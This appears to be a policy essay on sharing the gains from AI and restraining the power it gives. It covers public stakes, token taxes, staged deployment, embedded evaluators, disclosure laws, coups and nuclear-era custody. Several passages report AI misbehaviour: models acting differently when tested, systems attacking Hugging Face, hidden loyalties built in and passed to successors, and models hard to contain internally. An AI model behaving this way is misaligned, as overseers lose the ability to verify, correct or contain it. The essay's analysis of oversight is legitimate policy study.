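Axios reported that when OpenAI discussed giving the government shares, the White House was deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. Prospect suggests that Altman may see giving up a 5% stake as a bargain if it protects OpenAI from regulation or encourages the government to ban Chinese competitors. The government could also use its powers to demand shares, and Semafor suggests that export controls on Anthropic's models could become a step towards doing so.

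The government already has some interest in AI companies' success because it taxes their profits. But it taxes their competitors too, so it has less reason to care which company wins. If it owned shares in only a few AI companies, it would also have a reason to protect them from new rivals.

Prospect uses Norway as a warning because the country still licenses Arctic oil and gas projects despite its environmental ambitions. This example shows how a government can come to depend on an industry's revenue, but Norway's fund does not own the country's oil fields. The fund's 2025 pause on selling investments for ethical reasons is a closer comparison, because the government feared having to sell large technology holdings.

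David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) found that publicly owned American utilities and hospitals broke environmental laws more often than private ones and were less likely to face penalties. This suggests that regulators can be more lenient towards public owners. The result may not apply to a 5% stake in a private company, because governments ran these facilities themselves.

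Sanders sees ownership as a way to make AI safer, because a public commission could use its votes to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate the commission's seven members from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. At most four could belong to the same party, and the members would include experts in AI safety, labour, privacy and fund management.

With half of the votes, the commission could block many shareholder decisions. But shareholders usually elect directors and vote on matters such as mergers, not on whether to release a model, so the commission would have to work mainly through the directors it helped elect. It would also have to protect workers and the public while keeping the fund financially sound, and voters who expected $1,000 a year might object if a safety decision reduced the payment.

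CEPR, a left-leaning think tank co-founded by Dean Baker, argues that such a commission would not be independent. It says the Supreme Court has allowed President Trump to put anyone he wants in charge of every government agency except the Federal Reserve. A president who could replace the commissioners could use the fund to reward allies or punish a company that criticised the government.

The Hoover Institution shares the concern about political interference and cites Social Security as a precedent. When Congress created the program in 1935, policymakers considered investing its reserves in private companies. Critics feared that this would give Washington too much power over business, so the government invested the reserves only in its own bonds.

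Hoover thinks Canada's public pension fund is a better model. The fund manages more than C$700 billion, and its directors are chosen for their expertise through an independent process. Politicians cannot easily change its rules because changes require broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. An American AI fund with similar rules would be harder for one president to control, but Congress would have to give up much of its own power over the money.

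CEPR proposes instead that every corporation pay its profit tax in non-voting shares. At a 21% tax rate, the government would receive 21% of each company's shares and the same dividends per share as other owners. Companies would find this tax harder to avoid than today's, and a president could not use the shares to run a company such as Anthropic. The government would still gain when share prices rose, but it would own part of the whole corporate sector rather than part of a few AI companies.

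CEPR also warns that an AI fund could inflate a bubble by putting public money into overpriced shares. This objection applies more strongly to a fund that buys shares than to Sanders's, which would receive them as a tax. CEPR claims there is "zero evidence" in the data that AI will displace a large share of workers. The difficulties of recent graduates suggest this is too strong, although most people still have jobs.

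### Taxes on AI profits and use

Taxes could raise money for the public without making the government a shareholder. Amodei has proposed income support for many workers if AI permanently reduces the need for human labour, funded by taxes on relevant companies or higher taxes on investment gains. According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*, he warned other billionaires in January that if they did not support good taxes on AI wealth, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob".

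*Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) describes a more detailed plan that Anthropic published in June, with different policies for unemployment of 5%, 10% and an "unprecedented" level. At the highest level, the plan suggests permanent support such as a basic income or a sovereign wealth fund. American unemployment was 4.0% in November, below all three levels. But a plan tied to this rate could start too late, because the rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

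The amount a tax could raise depends on how much AI income the government can find and claim. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, models how productive AI would have to become to pay for transfers worth 11% of American GDP, or about $12,000 a year for each adult. The required productivity is

*γ*\* = [*b*/(*Θ*(1 − *c*)*q*)]^0.66.

Here *b* is the cost of the transfers as a share of GDP, *Θ* is the share of AI income that the government captures, and *c* is the share of that income lost to running costs and regulation. The remaining factors, such as how many tasks machines can do, make up *q*.

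If the government captured 14.5% of AI income, roughly the effective federal tax rate on company profits, AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive as today's automation on the tasks machines can do. If it captured a third, the figure would fall to 3.2. By the same formula, it would be about 2.5 if the government took half and 1.6 if it took everything. In this model, raising the government's share from 14.5% to a third lowers the required productivity more than going from a third to full nationalisation.

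That result depends on companies continuing to invest as much when taxes rise. Higher taxes might instead drive them abroad or slow innovation. The estimates also assume that costs use up 60% of AI income, although Nayebi stresses that these costs are very uncertain. Smaller transfers would be easier to afford. At today's level of taxation, AI would have to be about 3.3 times as productive as current automation to fund transfers worth 5% of GDP.

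Competition between AI companies would leave less profit to tax, but Nayebi does not conclude that governments should protect monopolies, which could overcharge customers and make them dependent on a few suppliers. He suggests making large AI companies disclose more about their contracts and suppliers, so that tax authorities can trace profits before companies move them elsewhere.

A token tax would fall on the use of AI instead of on profits. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process, and AI companies often charge customers for each one. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on the price of tokens, so a 10% tax on $1 of tokens would raise 10 cents. Cloud companies would check how many tokens an AI company had sold. If they could not verify the number, the government would charge a standard amount for that type of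 model, and auditors would inspect the company's systems only as a last resort.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a reliable way to count tokens from outside or set the standard amounts. A company could also avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on its own computers, and falling prices would shrink the revenue unless people used more AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* suggests that a token tax could reduce inequality at first but would eventually become irrelevant, because most income would go to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. Taxes on capital would then work better.

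### Countries without a leading AI company

Most countries cannot tax the full profits of a leading AI company or demand half of its shares, but they can tax local businesses that save money by using AI. Suppose a Kenyan bank replaces clerks whose wages total $10 million a year with an American AI system that costs $1 million a year. If those wages were taxed at 20%, Kenya would lose $2 million in revenue. But the bank would save $9 million, and a 30% tax on the extra profit would raise $2.7 million. Kenya would collect less if a foreign owner moved the profit abroad, or if competition forced the bank to lower its fees, though its customers would then benefit.

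A 10% token tax would raise only $100,000 from the same bank because AI is much cheaper than the clerks. It might raise nothing, since Irwin and colleagues want to tax consumers' use of AI and exempt sales between businesses. Kenya could instead make the bank withhold part of its payment to the American company as tax. Nayebi argues that such rules matter most for countries that mainly import AI, but the rules require capable tax officials and cooperation with other governments.

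The United States could also retaliate. It threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies. Irwin and colleagues therefore suggest that smaller countries introduce token taxes together. A group with a large shared market would be harder to pressure than Kenya alone.

Countries with savings can buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway does. Singapore also invests public reserves around the world and can spend up to half of the expected long-run returns. Poor countries have much less to invest, and many would have to borrow to buy shares.

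Sanders's bill could even make some foreign owners poorer, because it would take half of all shares in large American AI companies, including those held by Norway's fund, but pay only people in the United States. That restriction is hard to reconcile with his argument that AI grew out of the collective knowledge of humanity. The Windfall Clause would share the money worldwide, but people outside the United States have no way to make an American company sign it.

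## Which safeguards could restrain AI-given power

A public fund could pay every citizen $1,000 a year and still leave control of AI with the companies and governments that have it now. Even a fund that voted its shares would have little say over how an army or a police force used a model it had bought. According to Angelo's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (2026), Amodei said the power of a few AI companies came "almost overnight, almost by accident", which is also how a windfall arrives.

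### Why money is easier to restrain

The safeguards for oil income rely on some convenient properties of money. Officials can count it, store it, divide it, release it slowly and have someone else hold it. AI capability has these properties only in part:

| Property | Money in a fund | AI capability | Safeguard that relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable | Yes | Roughly, through tests | Audits and disclosure |
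| Storable | Yes, and it earns a return | The model keeps, but its lead over rivals shrinks | Saving |
| Divisible | Yes, and each payment leaves less in the fund | Others can get access, but the developer loses none of its own | Dividends |
| Slow to release | Yes | To customers, but the developer has it from the start | Spending rule |
| Held by someone else | Yes, such as a central bank | Partly, since the people who run a model can also use or copy it | Independent managers |

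METR's estimates of how long a task a model can handle may be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If Norway were that unsure of the size of its fund, 3% of an estimated 100 billion kroner could be anything from 1.3 billion to 6.9 billion. Unlike money, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested, which Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists among the main limits of outside testing.

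The chips that run AI are expensive physical objects that only a few companies can make, so a government can count them, ration them and find out who has them, much as it can with money. But a count of chips gives only a rough idea of what their owner can do, because better software gets more out of the same hardware.

### Holding a model back

The closest equivalent to a spending rule is staged deployment, in which a developer first gives a new model to a small group and widens access as it learns what the model can do. In September OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. It planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such a delay gives banks and software companies time to fix their weak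 points before criminals get the same abilities.

A developer that withholds a model from everyone else can still use it internally. Withholding a model therefore restrains the developer less than Norway's spending rule restrains its ministers, who cannot spend the money they leave in the fund.

Delaying a model's release to protect the public can increase the company's power over everyone else if the company uses the model for its own research in the meantime. Suppose a company finishes a model six months ahead of its rivals and tests it for four months before release. If it uses the model only for testing and stops its other research, its lead shrinks to two months. But if its researchers use the model and work twice as fast, they make eight months' worth of progress while the rivals make four, and the lead grows to ten months.

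In August, Anthropic said its staff used an unreleased "Model 2" "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called it one of many exploratory versions and had no plans to release it.

Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, that by November both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of the unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

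Others propose that AI companies keep their best models internal and sell only products built with them. That would make it harder for criminals to misuse the models, but it would leave the capability with a few thousand people who answer to a handful of executives. It also wouldn't protect anyone from a model that its developer cannot control. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

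Norwegians can check whether the government has kept to its rule by comparing the budget with the value of the fund. AI companies, however, set their own thresholds and judge whether their models have crossed them. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, while Anthropic concluded in a report that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

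Governments could instead decide who gets the strongest models, but they might favour friendly companies. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives asked for clear rules in place of case-by-case decisions. One startup founder warned that AI companies could learn to game whatever tests the rules relied on.

A rule meant to restrain AI developers as well as their customers would have to cover how developers use their own models internally. For example, it could cap how many copies of an untested model a company may run, or how much computing power those copies may use for AI research. Outsiders would then need some way to see what happens inside the company.

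### Inviting evaluators in

Outside evaluators used to test mostly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting AI systems that deceive their developers, argues that such tests could not have prevented OpenAI's systems from attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Evaluators also need to know how a company monitors its own use of a model and how it responds when something goes wrong.

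Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let evaluators work inside their companies, on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for METR. Six METR employees got equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research drew on eleven weeks of work and about fifteen interviews. METR used Anthropic's models for free but took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

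OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised employee-like access in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would examine its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the organisation's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, and Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

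Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow a closer comparison:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, data and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
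| What the company can keep out of a report | Non-public information | Confidential information, and staff remarks that nobody has confirmed | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

All three evaluators may tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions. The ban on results from internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table, because only the company can use those models. The safety committee on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation will receive Transluce's full findings, but the public will not.

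Anthropic's wider access has not given the public much more evidence. The company says the redactions in METR's report removed details that could help other AI developers go faster. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked about these redactions. Anthropic refused to hand over the full report. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

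Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His committee could judge whether METR's conclusions were sound without publishing any trade secrets, so the risk of helping competitors is a weak reason to refuse that request, unless Anthropic fears leaks.

Unlike AI evaluators, who need the company's permission, Brazil's auditors arrived whether or not the mayor wanted them, and most of their deterrent effect seems to have come from fear of the courts. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the industry and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors can legally fine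 a bank or restrict its business.

Gyges goes too far in dismissing the arrangement as a possible attempt to evade oversight. In an October review, METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning that the report could not rule out that the models pursue goals their developer did not intend. Evaluators can evidently publish bad news about their host, though they still depend on someone else to act on it.

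Governments have the same problem when testing is voluntary. On 3 December, a British minister said the country's AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment, according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). Yet three months earlier, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

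### What companies have to disclose

California and New York have made some disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, protect whistleblowers and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. They must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, but the public cannot read these summaries.

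New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered and far less for the largest. The fine would do little to deter a company that expected to gain months on its rivals, although the lawsuit and bad publicity might.

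These laws go further than the Santiago Principles, which sovereign wealth funds can ignore without penalty. In California, a developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its published plan. But the developer writes its own plan and can revise it, much as Chad's parliament rewrote its oil law when the money became tempting. The laws also cover only developers, so the public does not learn from them how an army or an intelligence agency uses a model.

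In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic supported both laws because nobody yet knew which risks would appear or how to test for them. He thinks disclosure is no longer enough. He wants outside testers to check every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The government could then block a model that failed, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

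Members of Congress have since made three major proposals for a federal AI regulator with the power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has become law. Such a regulator would itself have wide discretion, so Amodei would limit it to those four dangers and add protection against political favouritism. He does not explain in his essay how that protection would work.

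### Dividing control

In the Swiss leadership experiments, leaders with more options took more from their followers. Publishing leaders' choices might shame some of them into taking less, but requiring someone else's consent removes the option of taking more on their own. For AI, this means preventing anyone from directing the most powerful systems alone.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why this matters in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal has defeated many attempts to seize power, and the paper describes three ways in which a small group might exploit this:

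- A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to that leader personally.
- Someone at a developer could build a hidden loyalty into a model, which might pass it on when it helps to train its successors.
- A few people could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or hack their opponents.

Replacing officers with AI could make illegal orders more likely to be carried out. Suppose an illegal order needs ten officers, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If ten copies of one AI model with the same 20% chance of refusing replace them, the copies will probably all make the same choice, so the chance that all ten obey is closer to 80%. Real officers influence one another, so their choices are less independent than this calculation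 assumes. A model that reliably refused illegal orders, however, would be safer than any army of people. The risk therefore depends heavily on who trains the model and who can check the result.

Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to agree that AI systems must not help anyone seize power, and to have outsiders search models for hidden loyalties. They also suggest giving several institutions access to the strongest systems, so that a legislature or court could use them to check the executive. No one has yet attempted a coup using AI in this way, so the argument depends on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. A leader who had no plan to seize power could still be tempted once AI made it possible.

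Amodei proposes four limits on the state:

- Autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts, laws and senior officers. A legal panel or the judiciary might control an off switch.
- The government could not use fully autonomous weapons inside the country at all.
- Agencies could no longer buy Americans' personal data from companies for mass analysis.
- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's own.

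The domestic ban is the easiest of these to check, because a police force can hardly hide that it uses armed robots. The off switch is harder to check. Judges could use it only if they learned of an abuse in time, understood it and could rely on the machine to stop, and whoever built the system could include a way to bypass the switch. The limit on buying data would restrict one means of mass surveillance but would not affect what a government collects itself, such as recordings of conversations in public places.

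### Who controls the companies

Amodei also worries about companies powerful enough to capture a state, as the East India Company once was. He offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example of how to restrain them. The trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, so they do not gain personally when the company profits from taking a risk.

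Fortune reported in October 2026 that a single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost every matter the trust does not control. The seven co-founders hold that share through a company they own, and the arrangement ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The founders and the trust could restrain each other, and outside investors can't push either towards quicker profits. But the public elects neither, and the company can amend the trust's powers.

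A board may also have less power in practice than on paper. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had a duty to the company's mission but not to its investors, dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Anthropic's trust has not yet faced a test like that. If it tried to stop the company from using its best model, it would need employees to cooperate.

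### The dispute with the Pentagon

A company can sometimes restrain a government. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions, cut back its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of citizens.

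In August a federal court in California found that one version of Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for what the company had said. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, issued under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

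The government has reason to object when an AI supplier limits how the military uses its product. Voters did not choose Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an army that depends on a supplier's approval has given that supplier a kind of veto. But if the supplier has no say and the law sets no limits, whoever runs the Pentagon decides. One company's refusal protects the public only until another agrees to take its place. Congress could settle the matter by writing the limits into law, which would bind the government whichever company it bought from.

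### The American nuclear monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb. This windfall was a capability, and much of the argument about it concerned the same questions of custody, secrecy and rivals.

The army ran the wartime atomic programme, and scientists campaigned against the first bill to regulate it, which would have left the military with a large role. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead gave the laboratories, factories and bombs to a commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. A joint committee of Congress supervised the commission. The armed forces had the aircraft to drop a bomb but could get the bomb only on the president's order. In 1948 the military asked for custody of the bombs, but President Harry Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use one.

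This division of control worked partly because bombs are physical objects, which civilians could count, keep in a guarded store and withhold from the military. There were also very few of them, about nine in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. An AI model is a file, and its developer uses the same file for research, business and perhaps weapons, so nobody can lock it away from the military and still use it for research or business.

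Secrecy weakened the arrangement from the start. The Act treated information about bombs as secret from the moment anyone produced it. For several years, even the members of Congress who supervised the commission did not know how many bombs the country had. The Act also ended cooperation with Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb and went on to test its own in 1952.

Abroad, the United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly. Under the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, an international authority would own or control every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, from mining onwards. It would inspect all countries, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system worked, the United States would destroy its bombs.

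The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with countries first banning and destroying atomic weapons and then discussing inspection, and it insisted on keeping its veto. The American plan would have required it to open its territory and stop its own work while the United States still had bombs. If the United States had accepted the Soviet plan instead, it would have disarmed with no way to check whether anyone else was building a bomb. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. Stalin's programme was already under way, helped by spies, so he might have rejected any version.

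The American nuclear monopoly ended in August 1949 with the first Soviet test, about four years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely. Even during the monopoly, the United States could not dictate to the Soviet Union, which blockaded West Berlin for nearly a year before it had a bomb. After the monopoly ended, the division of control over American weapons gradually disappeared. Presidents gave the armed forces custody of most of the weapons so that they could respond quickly to an attack, and a president can now order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

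AI could put the same pressure on divided control much sooner. The United States had four years to negotiate before it lost its lead, but an AI company's lead may last a few months.

### Whether restraint helps rivals

Companies and governments that limit themselves may lose to those that do not. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in September said that companies keep building AI partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that Anthropic has written that, without global coordination, companies and governments will have to make hard safety decisions under competitive pressure. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon shows how quickly a competitor can step in.

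This objection is strongest against safeguards that slow development, such as long tests before release or limits on internal research. It is weak against several others. A ban on the domestic use of autonomous weapons would not weaken an army abroad. China would not benefit if American police could no longer buy personal data in bulk, or if a company needed two people to approve a change to its model's instructions. These measures limit what leaders can do to their own citizens, employees and customers, with little or no effect on the speed of development.

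A law can also slow all domestic companies together, so that none gains by being careless. According to Mills, Altman endorsed a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for limits across the industry. According to White, Amodei wants a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Leading companies may like rules that preserve their lead, so legislators have reason to check who would benefit from the details.

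Foreign rivals are harder to restrain. Amodei proposes that democracies share advanced chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and protect civil liberties at home, and other countries could join on the same terms. A longer lead would give the coalition more time for safety tests. But a country shut out of it would have much the same reason to make its own chips as Britain and the Soviet Union had to build their own atomic bombs in the 1940s. The coalition would also concentrate power in a few governments, which makes the limits on its own members more important.

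Winning the AI race is worth less if the winner cannot control what it has built. According to Mills' sources, the newest models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. A state that rushed such a model into its army might endanger itself as much as its rival. Even hostile governments therefore share an interest in some limits, although each might still hope the other would be the one to slow down.

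Any agreement would need inspection, the point on which the Baruch Plan failed. Gyges quotes a passage in which Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying promises to slow down. But Anthropic has so far refused to show METR's full evidence to a committee of the British parliament, and it would be unlikely to show more to inspectors from China. A treaty might therefore have to begin with limits that inspectors can check without learning as many secrets. For example, they can count the chips in a data centre and measure its electricity use without seeing the model that runs there.
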